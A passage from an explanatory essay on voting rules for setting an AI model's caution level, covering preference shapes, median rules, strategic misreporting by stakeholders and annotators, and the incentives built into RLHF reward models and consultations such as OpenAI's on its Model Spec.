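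The developer could instead set different limits for different people, such as 20 for security researchers and 60 for everyone else. It would then need evidence of who was a researcher, because anyone who wanted a less cautious model would have a reason to claim to be one.

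## Stakeholders whose preferences have neither shape

The rules for mixed groups assume that every stakeholder is single-peaked or single-dipped, but most rankings of five caution settings have neither shape. Suppose someone ranks them 25, 75, 0, 100, 50. This ranking isn't single-peaked, because it has two high points, 25 and 75, with the worst value between them. It isn't single-dipped either, because this person prefers 25 to 0, even though 0 is further from the worst value. Before relying on the theorems, a developer needs some idea of how many people have rankings with neither shape.

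### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

In 2025, OpenAI consulted just over 1,000 people on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained the ranking. Three of the answers represented different opinions about how best to reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

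OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the rankings into changes by looking for patterns in the disagreements, not by a fixed voting procedure. A reasoning model proposed amendments and tested which would bring the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. Separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals by hand. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed.

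Staff then reviewed the proposals, also weighing safety policy, changes already under way, and risks that can't be seen in a single prompt, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set some aside. It didn't check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. The company made the decisions, using the public's input as evidence, although OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this kind of consultation as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used".

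Participants could hardly have worked out what a false ranking would achieve. That probably helped keep the rankings honest, but only until someone, such as a trade association, learned how OpenAI reads them.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) did use a formula in a follow-up analysis, *CoVal*. They showed 982 people three answers to each prompt and combined their rankings by averaging each answer's position. They used the result to test a scoring method, not to decide what the Spec should say. Averaging positions would reward lying if it were used as a voting rule. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. Honest rankings give A an average position of 1.4 and B an average of 1.6, so A wins. If the two who prefer B falsely put A last, A's average worsens to 1.8 and B wins.

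The participants in the original study also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. Hitzig and colleagues averaged those ratings too, which rewards exaggeration just as averaging favourite settings does.

### Why rankings of answers don't reveal a shape

One prompt in the data OpenAI released asks whether people should stop eating beef. The four answers are a balanced summary, a defence of personal choice, a defence of beef as part of many cultures, and an argument that eating cows is wrong. All four engage with the question, so they can't be ordered from least to most cautious. A person's ranking of them shows their views on even-handedness and beef.

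Participants ranked each set of answers twice, once by their own preference and once by what would be best for the world. One participant put the answer about culture first in the personal ranking and last in the ranking for the world. The theorems assume each stakeholder has a single ranking, so a developer would have to specify which of the two to submit. The choice matters a lot for a caution setting, since some stakeholders want caution mainly for other people's sake.

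Some answers do differ in caution. Hitzig and colleagues report that participants disagreed about, among other things, whether to refuse or engage. But if someone ranks a refusal last for a question about medication and first for a request to forge documents, the rankings don't show where they would put a single setting that affects both. They may also have disliked a half-cautious answer because it was badly written.

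Larger datasets have the same limitation. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* presents 233,319 comparisons between answers, made by annotators in five countries. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to rank several levels of AI caution.

A developer could check the shape of people's preferences itself by showing them how five versions of a model, each more cautious than the last, respond to the same batch of requests, and asking them to rank the versions. Three versions would be too few, because every ranking of three is single-peaked, single-dipped or both. With five, only 16 of the 120 possible rankings are single-peaked, so if most people gave one of those, it would probably not be by chance.

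### How single-peaked political opinions are

Political scientists have measured preference shapes for other questions. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used data from nine Deliberative Polls covering thirteen issues. In a Deliberative Poll, the organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and answer the same questions again at the end.

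For each issue, List and colleagues looked for the order of the options that made the largest share of participants single-peaked. That share averaged 51% before the weekend and 61% after it across the thirteen issues. The table shows some of the results, and its third column gives the minimum share that the best order is guaranteed to reach, whatever people's rankings, if nobody ranks two options equally.

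| Issue | Options | Lowest possible share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing property tax between towns, New Haven | 4 | 33% | 52% | 80% |
| Electricity policies, Texas (average of six polls) | 4 | 33% | 48% | 60% |
| Electricity goals, Texas (one of three polls) | 5 | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| Airport expansion, New Haven | 3 | 67% | 77% | 81% |
| Head of state, Australia | 3 | 67% | 83% | 78% |
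| Future of the monarchy, Britain | 3 | 67% | 65% | 65% |

The British figure is no better than chance, and is slightly below the minimum because some people rated options equally. The high Australian figures are also less impressive than they look, because any three options would produce at least 67%.

These shares may be too high to use as a guide for a caution setting. List and colleagues chose whichever order fitted the answers best, so any other order would have given the same share or a lower one. For eight of the thirteen issues, the best order changed over the weekend. A developer can't choose the order of a caution setting's values, because 25 always lies between 0 and 50.

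The New Haven tax question is the closest match to a caution setting. Its options run from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to compulsory sharing. This natural order fit participants' preferences best both before and after the weekend, but only about half of the 132 participants had single-peaked preferences at the start, and a fifth still did not at the end.

The airport options also have a natural order, from ending passenger flights to keeping them as they were to expanding them. After deliberation, 19% of participants had preferences that were not single-peaked in this order. With three options, this means they liked both changes at least as much as the status quo, so at most 19% can have been single-dipped.

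### What deliberation adds

The improvement came mostly on issues that had received little public attention. The average share hardly changed for the three prominent issues (the airport, the Australian head of state and the monarchy), but rose by about 13 percentage points for the other ten.

For ten of the issues, List and colleagues split the participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly after the weekend. The share with single-peaked preferences rose by about 15 points among the better informed and 5 points among the rest. On the New Haven tax question, 87% of the better informed ended up single-peaked, compared with 71% of the others.

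An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that the discussions themselves were responsible. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and half discussed taxes first. In each group, most or all of the change on taxes came while it was discussing taxes.

Agreement about the best option decreased on nine of the thirteen issues, by the measure List and colleagues used. Participants came to see the options along a common line while still disagreeing about where on it to be, and the median requires only that common line.

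A developer could therefore organise discussions before it asks stakeholders for their favourite settings. This might also help with people who answer questions on which they have no opinion, which worries Ghafouri and colleagues. But briefing materials that present caution as one scale could teach participants to think of it that way. Someone who believed that biology and hate speech needed different treatment might drop the idea because they couldn't express it on the ballot. An independent organisation should write the materials, and the discussion should leave open whether the model ought to have a single setting.

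A median rule can be useful even if some stakeholders don't have single-peaked preferences. Those who do can't gain by lying, whatever preferences the others have. If a consultation on caution resembled New Haven's after the weekend, about four in five people would have no reason to lie, though the remaining fifth might.

### When people want anything but the present setting

Some people think that the current policy has failed and would welcome a change in either direction. Egan (2014) studied them in *Do Something Politics and Double-Peaked Policy Preferences*, using specially designed national surveys in the United States. When the public thinks that current policy deals badly with a problem, and there are credible alternatives to its left and right, many Americans prefer both the liberal and the conservative policy to the moderate status quo. Egan calls these preferences double-peaked.

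When there are only three policies to rank, a double-peaked preference is the same as a single-dipped one. On a longer scale they can differ, because someone who wants to move away from the middle in either direction may not want to go all the way to an extreme.

Suppose caution is currently at 50, and the model has recently given out dangerous instructions while refusing ordinary requests. Four of five stakeholders think the setting has failed. From best to worst, two of them rank the values 25, 75, 0, 100, 50, and the other two rank them 75, 25, 100, 0, 50. The fifth stakeholder likes 50 best. The median of the five favourites is 50, which four stakeholders rank last. Either 25 or 75 would beat 50 by four votes to one, which could not happen if all five stakeholders had single-peaked preferences.

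If one of the stakeholders who want 25 lies and reports 75, the median rises from 50 to 75, which all four critics prefer. It would be hard to blame that person for the lie, which spares a large majority a result they all dislike.

Egan finds that double-peaked preferences are less common where people disagree about a policy's goal, and more common after events that make a problem seem more serious. It isn't obvious how the first finding applies to AI, where nearly everyone shares the goals of fewer dangerous answers and fewer needless refusals but people disagree about which matters more. The second applies more clearly, since a developer that consults stakeholders straight after a public failure should expect more of them to prefer a change in either direction to the present setting.

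The dip in such a preference also depends on the current setting. If the developer moved caution to 75 and that failed too, the same stakeholders might come to like 75 least. The preferences the developer learned in one consultation could therefore be out of date by the next.

### When a customer can leave

Another standard example of two-peaked preferences in economics involves a public service that people can opt out of. Suppose a family that can afford a private school votes on how much to spend on state schools. If spending is high, the state school is good enough and the family uses it. If spending is low, the family pays for a private school but has a low tax bill. Middling spending is worst, because the family still goes private and also pays substantial taxes for a school it doesn't use. If very high spending would cost the family more in taxes than the extra quality is worth, its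 favourite level is below the maximum, and its preferences have neither shape.

A business customer can similarly leave an AI developer by switching to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The comparison is imperfect because the family keeps paying taxes after it leaves the state school, while a company that switches models can stop paying the developer. The company may then have no interest in how cautious the old model is.

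A hypothetical Firm F values the developer's model at 11, 15, 9, 5 and 2 at caution settings of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and values an open-weight model at 10. It stays with the developer at 0 and 25 and switches to the open-weight model at 50 and above, so the five settings give it 11, 15, 10, 10 and 10. These values have a single peak at 25 and are flat from 50 upward. The firm doesn't gain by lying under a median rule, because a false report can never bring the setting closer to 25, and all settings of 50 and above are worth the same to the firm.

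The firm can have a second peak only if the setting still affects it after it has left. Perhaps fraudsters use the developer's model against the firm's customers, and a more cautious setting reduces the damage.

| Caution setting | Value of the better model | Losses from other people's misuse | Total for Firm F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| 25 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 75 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
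| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The firm now ranks the settings 25, 100, 75, 50, 0. It most wants a fairly permissive model that it can use itself. If it can't have that, it wants the model locked down for everyone else. A company whose rivals depended on the developer's model might instead prefer whichever setting served those rivals worst.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that real customers think this way. But the ability to switch isn't enough by itself to give a customer two peaks. A developer that suspects a double-peaked preference should look for a reason the customer would still care about the setting after leaving.

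### How much a liar needs to know

Moulin's theorem doesn't rule out that Firm F could gain by lying, because the firm's preferences aren't single-peaked. But lying can be risky, since a false report that helps when others vote one way may hurt when they vote another, and the firm may not know how they will vote. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, measures how much a stakeholder has to know to lie without that risk. In the paper's model, each stakeholder has one favourite value but may rank the other values in any way, including ties.

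A *safe manipulation* is a false report that, given the reports the liar already knows, leads to a better result than honesty for at least one combination of the remaining reports and never leads to a worse one.

Yoshimura proves an exact formula for generalised median rules with *n* stakeholders and *n* − 1 phantom votes, on a scale with a finite number of values:

*fewest reports a liar must know* = 1 + min(*L*, *R*)

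*L* is the number of phantoms at the lowest value on the scale, and *R* is the number at the highest. With five stakeholders, the plain median has two phantoms at each end, so a liar must know at least three of the other four reports.

For example, suppose Firm F knows that three of the other four stakeholders have reported 50, 50 and 100. If it honestly reports 25, the setting will be 50 whatever the fourth stakeholder reports. If it falsely reports 100, the setting will be 50, 75 or 100, depending on the fourth stakeholder's report. The firm prefers both 75 and 100 to 50, so lying may get it a better setting and can't get it a worse one.

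Now suppose the firm knows only two of the reports, 50 and 100. The other two stakeholders might both report 25. An honest report from the firm would then set the parameter to 25, its favourite, while a report of 100 would set it to 50. The firm can rule out getting its favourite only once it knows of three reports above its favourite or three below it.

If there are no phantoms at the ends, knowing one other report can be enough for a stakeholder to misreport without risk. Suppose the developer puts all four phantoms at 50, so the setting stays at 50 unless all five reports lie on one side of it. If Firm F knows that one other stakeholder has reported 100, an honest report of 25 guarantees a setting of 50. Reporting 100 can't give Firm F a worse result, and if the other three stakeholders report 75 or more, it raises the setting to at least 75.

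The formula gives the following results for the phantom votes that came up when every stakeholder was single-peaked.

| Phantom votes | Fewest reports a liar must know |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 3 |
| 0, 100, 100, 100 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1 |
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 1 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 1 |

This gives the developer a new reason to choose between the six rules, which are all equally strategy-proof if everyone is single-peaked. Leaning towards caution now has the drawback of reducing the number of reports a liar must know. In a consultation with 1,001 stakeholders, that number is 501 under the plain median but 251 with 250 phantoms at 0 and 750 at 100. Evenly spread phantoms do much worse, because at most a few of them are at the ends. A developer who chose them to reproduce what averaging does in practice would give up most of this protection.

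None of the rules Yoshimura considers does better than the plain median on this measure. These rules use only the stakeholders' favourite values, treat everyone alike and follow unanimous votes, and the winning value never loses because somebody switches their vote to it. Under any such rule, there is some situation in which a stakeholder who knows half of the stakeholders' reports, rounded up, can lie safely. With an odd number of stakeholders, the plain median is the only generalised median rule that reaches this limit.

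Other kinds of rule reach it too, including some that a developer should avoid. A rule needs only to treat all stakeholders alike, choose any value that more than half of them like best, and keep the winner the same if it gains votes. Choosing the value with the most first choices meets these conditions, given a fixed tie-break. But under that rule the child-safety group, whose preferences are single-peaked, did better by voting for 50 than for its true favourite, 100. A good score on Yoshimura's measure is therefore a reason to prefer one median rule to another, but a poor reason to replace the median with a different kind of rule.

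### Liars who accept some risk

Older ways of comparing rules lead to almost the opposite conclusion. One, which Yoshimura takes from Arribillaga and Massó, compares rules by the preferences under which someone could ever gain by lying. By that standard, the plain median is among the most manipulable of the generalised medians that always follow a unanimous vote. Whatever one person reports, the others' votes can still put the setting anywhere on the scale, which leaves more chances to gain by lying.

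Another approach counts the situations in which somebody could gain by lying about their preferences. Under certain conditions, one of the rules with the fewest such situations keeps a fixed status quo unless everyone votes for the same alternative. Although this rule offers few chances to gain by lying, a stakeholder may need to know only one other vote to do so with little risk. If they know that somebody else will block their favourite, they lose nothing by voting for a compromise instead.

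Yoshimura's measure is reassuring mainly when stakeholders are cautious and know little. It assigns no probabilities, so a lie counts as unsafe even if it would backfire only once in a million cases. Suppose Firm F knows that two of the reports are 50 and 100 and has to guess the other two. Lying gains it 2 points if those are also 50 and 100, but loses it 4 if both are 25. A firm that thinks the first case much more likely than the second will probably lie.

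In a large consultation, a stakeholder can learn nearly everything that matters from an opinion poll, without seeing any individual report. If a reliable poll found that 70% of the 1,001 stakeholders wanted a setting above 25, Firm F could be almost certain that it couldn't get its favourite, even without knowing 501 reports. A company that can afford good polling would have an advantage over one that can't.

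The measure also covers only one stakeholder lying at a time, but a trade association may know what hundreds of its members will report and can advise them all to misreport together. Nor does the measure reflect how much a lie would benefit the liar or harm everyone else.

Developers can make it harder for stakeholders to learn each other's reports by collecting them privately, all at the same time, and publishing the totals only after the consultation closes. Those totals would still help liars in the next consultation if the same stakeholders took part and their views had changed little. Secrecy also can't stop stakeholders from revealing their preferences through public campaigning. The groups that care most about caution tend to announce what they want, though they can still report a different value.

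Secrecy does not help the group of five stakeholders in which four thought that 50 had failed. If none of them knows what the others will report, they may all decide that honesty is safest, and the median will then be the value that four of them like least.

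## Caution learned from annotators' comparisons

Many developers' models learn caution through reinforcement learning from human feedback, rather than from a number the developer sets. If annotators tend to choose refusals over risky answers, the model becomes more cautious. The rule that combines the annotators' choices can give them a reason to misreport their preferences.

### The voting rule in a reward model

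A reward model gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that an annotator prefers one answer to the other. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores mean 50% and a one-point lead means about 73%. The developer chooses the scores that best fit the annotators' choices.

Halpern and colleagues explain that these scores rank answers by the *Borda rule*, a voting method that scores each answer by its average success rate against the others. In the best fit, the model's predicted average success rate for each answer must equal the actual one, because otherwise changing that answer's score would improve the fit. Answers with higher scores also have higher predicted averages, so ranking by score gives the same order as the Borda rule. The result assumes that the developer has plenty of comparisons and that each answer's score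 can vary independently.

Suppose 100 annotators rank a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal. From best to worst, 55 choose partial, full, refusal, and the other 45 choose full, partial, refusal. Now suppose 11 of the 45 falsely say they prefer the refusal to the partial answer.

| Answer | Borda score if everyone is honest | Borda score if 11 lie |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | 77.5% | 72% |
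| Full answer | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Refusal | 0% | 5.5% |

The lie makes the full answer win. Averaging each answer's position across rankings, as Hitzig and colleagues did, is the same rule and so has the same weakness. The liars rank the full answer first, refusal second and the partial answer, which is the middle option, last. A developer can't distinguish this from the honest ranking of an annotator with single-dipped preferences.

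Nobody wants the refusal, but including it makes the lie possible. If the annotators compare five nearly identical refusals instead of one, three liars are enough, because each can mark the partial answer down five times. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates are common because language models phrase the same answer in many ways. They describe a correction that gives less weight to crowded groups of answers.

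Developers often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before they fit the scores. The ranking then depends on how many head-to-head votes an answer wins. In the example, the partial answer wins both of its votes even if all 45 annotators lie. If an odd number of annotators all report single-peaked rankings along a scale of caution, this method picks the median of their favourite answers. It isn't strategy-proof in general, because annotators can submit rankings that aren't single-peaked and create a cycle in which every answer loses to another.

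Real reward models score answers by shared features, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report that this can violate even Pareto efficiency, because a fitted model may give the lower score to an answer that every annotator preferred.

The Borda rule has an advantage for a mixed group because it counts every comparison, whatever the shape of the annotator's preferences. Single-dipped annotators, who prefer the extremes, can therefore lower the score of a half-cautious answer. On a continuous scale, a strategy-proof rule would have to ignore those annotators.

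### Averaging people's priorities

An earlier proposal drew on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues suggested estimating how much weight each participant gives to each feature of an outcome, then averaging those weights across participants. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses what happens when participants report their weights strategically.

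Their model has a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Only the direction of a list of weights matters, so every report has length 1. The chance that two lists rank a random pair of outcomes the same way is

*agreement* = 1 − *angle between the lists* / 180°

Suppose 60% of annotators judge answers only by usefulness and 40% only by safety. Their weights for usefulness and safety are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90° apart, so the groups disagree on half of all pairs. If everyone reports honestly, the average is (0.6, 0.4), about 34° from the majority's weights. The minority therefore wins 34/90, or about 37%, of the disputes, slightly less than its 40% share of annotators. If the groups' weights were 150° apart, it would win only about a quarter.

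The majority can do better by reporting (0.75, −0.67), as though it disliked safe answers. The average becomes

0.6 × (0.75, −0.67) + 0.4 × (0, 1) ≈ (0.45, 0)

The result points in exactly the majority's true direction, so the minority wins no disputes. The minority can't improve on this by changing its report, so the two reports form a pure equilibrium, meaning that each group submits one definite report and neither gains by changing it. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium, because the larger group can always cancel out whatever the smaller one reports. When the groups are similar in size and nearly opposed, no pure equilibrium exists. With a 60/40 split, this is the case when their weights are about 138° or more apart.

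Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate if they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Real groups are less uniform and know less, so 0% is an extreme result. Taking the median of each weight would remove the reason to lie but wouldn't help this minority, since the median would always be the majority's weight. Random dictatorship would settle 40% of disputes in the minority's favor.

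### A median of learned weights

Annotators usually compare answers instead of reporting weights. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, designed a median rule for that case. They first prove that if annotators can have any preferences, every exactly strategy-proof method with *k* annotators achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total welfare in the worst case.

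The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose one of 100 annotators is a dictator who gets a benefit of 1 from answer A and almost 1 from answer B. The other 99 get almost nothing from A and 1 from B. The dictator chooses A, for a total benefit of about 1, although B would have given almost 100. A method that always chooses between two fixed answers does no better if nobody likes either of them.

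To avoid this, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the possible preferences. Each annotator values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and the developer can train the model to any combination of features within fixed limits for each one. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from that person's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature, for every set of weights within those margins.
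3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If annotators could report their weights directly, taking the median would be exactly strategy-proof. The median determines whether the model should have as much or as little of a feature as possible, and annotators can't gain by pushing it away from the end they prefer. This is in effect a separate majority vote between the two ends for each feature, much like the vote that works for single-dipped firms when two settings form a square.

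When caution is estimated from comparisons, errors can change the result if the median is close, which leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. An annotator can gain at most on the order of √(*d*/*n*) by lying, multiplied by a factor for how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. Here *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per annotator. Quadrupling *n* halves this limit.

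The price in accuracy has two parts, on the order of

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

The second part grows with the number of annotators. If that number doubles, each annotator must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant, so the developer needs eight times as many comparisons in total.

The first part shrinks as annotators join if opinions are spread evenly around the average, because the median weight then approaches the average weight. This doesn't happen when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. If 60% of annotators give caution a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3, the median is −1 and the average is 0.6, however many annotators there are. The median method then minimises caution, although maximising it would give higher total welfare.

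The method also can't properly represent the preferences in a mixed consultation. If caution is a single feature, a weighted sum can only rise or fall with it, so everyone's favorite setting must be 0 or 100. A user with a peak at 50 doesn't fit, and neither does Firm A, which ranks the settings 0, 100, 75, 25, 50 from best to worst. Of the ten comparisons between those settings, Firm A prefers the more cautious one in five and the less cautious one in five. The method would therefore estimate a weight close to zero for Firm A, even though the firm may care a great deal about the setting.

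Adding the square of caution as a second feature would allow both peaks and dips. But the developer can't vary caution and its square independently (if caution is always 0, so is its square), so the assumption behind the guarantee fails.

### Choosing by effects on welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that people value answers by weighted sums, but they start from the effects of the finished model. They summarise these in an *impact*, a list of numbers showing how much of each feature the model's choices deliver compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is then

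*welfare* = the sum over all features of (*the person's weight* × *the impact on that feature*)

The possible impacts form a convex set, so a developer can mix any two of them. Choosing a model then means choosing one point in this set. For example, the developer can maximise total welfare, with or without guaranteeing everyone a fixed minimum.

One strategy-proof way to choose the point is to hold a separate vote between two answers on each question the model will face. A vote for an answer can only make it more likely, so everyone does best by voting for the one they prefer. Random dictatorship is a special case. If 60% of people would answer a question one way and 40% the other, the model gives those answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The developer doesn't have to draw a person each time, because it can train a single model to produce nearly the same welfare on average.

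Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much total welfare random dictatorship loses, compared with the model that maximises it, on four sets of real human choices. The table's last column shows the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a question.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Language model answers | 26.0% | 60 points |
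| Charitable food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Self-driving car crashes | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss is smaller when people agree more. In theory, it can come arbitrarily close to total, because a lottery doesn't account for how strongly a small group may feel.

They also prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons is strategy-proof if annotators always choose the answer they prefer. This is consistent with the example in which 11 liars changed the winner, because the trained models do different things. In the proof, the model chooses between two given answers, picking each as often as the annotators did. An annotator who falsely claims to prefer refusals to partial answers only gets more refusals. In the example, the model looks for the best of several answers, so an annotator can help a favorite by lowering a rival's score. A chatbot that could write many different replies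 is closer to the example.

Even with two options, annotators can gain by always choosing the answer they prefer if their choices would normally reflect how strongly they feel. Suppose one of ten annotators slightly prefers the cautious answer and chooses it 60% of the time. Choosing it every time would raise the model's probability of giving that answer by 4 percentage points. This is hard to call a lie, but it has the same effect as exaggerating a number that will be averaged with others.

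Some single-dipped stakeholders fit this framework because Wojtowicz and colleagues allow squared features, which can describe someone who finds a half-refusal worse than either a full answer or a plain refusal. Adding squares raised prediction accuracy on the kidney data from 87.8% to 89.1%, but lowered it on two of the other datasets. They don't report how many people had peaks or dips.

Firm A still doesn't fit, because its costs are highest when the model answers some doubtful requests and refuses others. Its preference on one request therefore depends on how the model handles the rest, which a sum of separate effects can't express. Random dictatorship with a separate draw for each request would produce this mixture, so Firm A would rather have the developer draw one person and follow that person's preferences on every request.

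### Why developers should record who chose what

Pooling the comparisons also destroys information that a strategy-proof rule may need. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that when there are many possible answers, it is impossible to tell from pooled comparisons how many people like each one best. Random dictatorship therefore can't be run on the pooled data.

For example, suppose half of the annotators rank three settings 0, 50, 100, from best to worst, and half rank them 100, 50, 0. Every comparison between two settings is a tie. Every comparison is also a tie if half rank them 50, 0, 100 and half rank them 100, 0, 50. But in the first case nobody likes 50 best and everyone is single-peaked, while in the second case half like 50 best and the other half are single-dipped. A developer that wants to know the shapes of annotators' preferences must keep a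 record of each annotator's choices.

Kim and colleagues propose a method that works without such records. It estimates which group sizes are consistent with the pooled comparisons and gives each group's favourite answer a probability related to the group's possible size. A group can still gain by lying, but the method caps the probability that the group can secure for its favourite. The cap rises with the group's true share of the population and reaches 100% only if the group is the whole population. Ordinary training that always picks the highest-scoring answer has no such cap, and a very slim majority can be enough to settle the outcome.

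### Whether annotators really lie

None of this research documents annotators misreporting their preferences to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues raise the possibility that annotators do so to promote narratives they favour. Feffer and colleagues derive their result from a model of rational groups. The bots that Wojtowicz and colleagues removed from the Moral Machine data show that an open website attracts automated responses, but not that anybody was trying to change how cars behave.

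Paid annotators probably rarely exaggerate their preferences. They may not know which product their work will affect or ever use it, and they risk losing work if their choices look odd. Each annotator also has very little influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues' data on language model answers comes from 2,387 people. If a model matched their choices and gave them equal weight, one person who went from choosing the cautious answer 60% of the time to always choosing it would raise the model's probability of giving that answer by less than 0.02 percentage points.

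Carelessness among annotators is better documented than strategic answering, including in Ghafouri and colleagues' work on inconsistent annotators. In the kidney data, people who saw the same question again gave a different answer 6.9% of the time. A developer that relies on paid annotators should probably worry about carelessness and whom it hires before it worries about strategic answering.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody lies, because these lies are hard to detect. An annotator who ranks refusals above partial answers may be manipulating the result or may sincerely dislike half-answers. A developer could test for strategic behaviour by offering some annotators a bonus if the trained model turns out more cautious, then comparing their choices with everyone else's. This would show whether annotators lie when they have a stake in how the model turns out, but not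 how often they have such a stake.

The danger is greater when the people giving feedback care about the result and can organise. If 300 of the 2,387 annotators made the same change together, the probability would move by about 5 percentage points, which could decide a close contest between two answers. Any user can press a thumbs-up button, and some users care a great deal about how a model behaves, as the campaign for GPT-4o's return showed. If a developer invited Firm A, its competitors and the child-safety group to supply comparisons, they would have much more at stake than a paid annotator, so the developer would have good reason to use a strategy-proof method, or at least one that caps what a group can gain.
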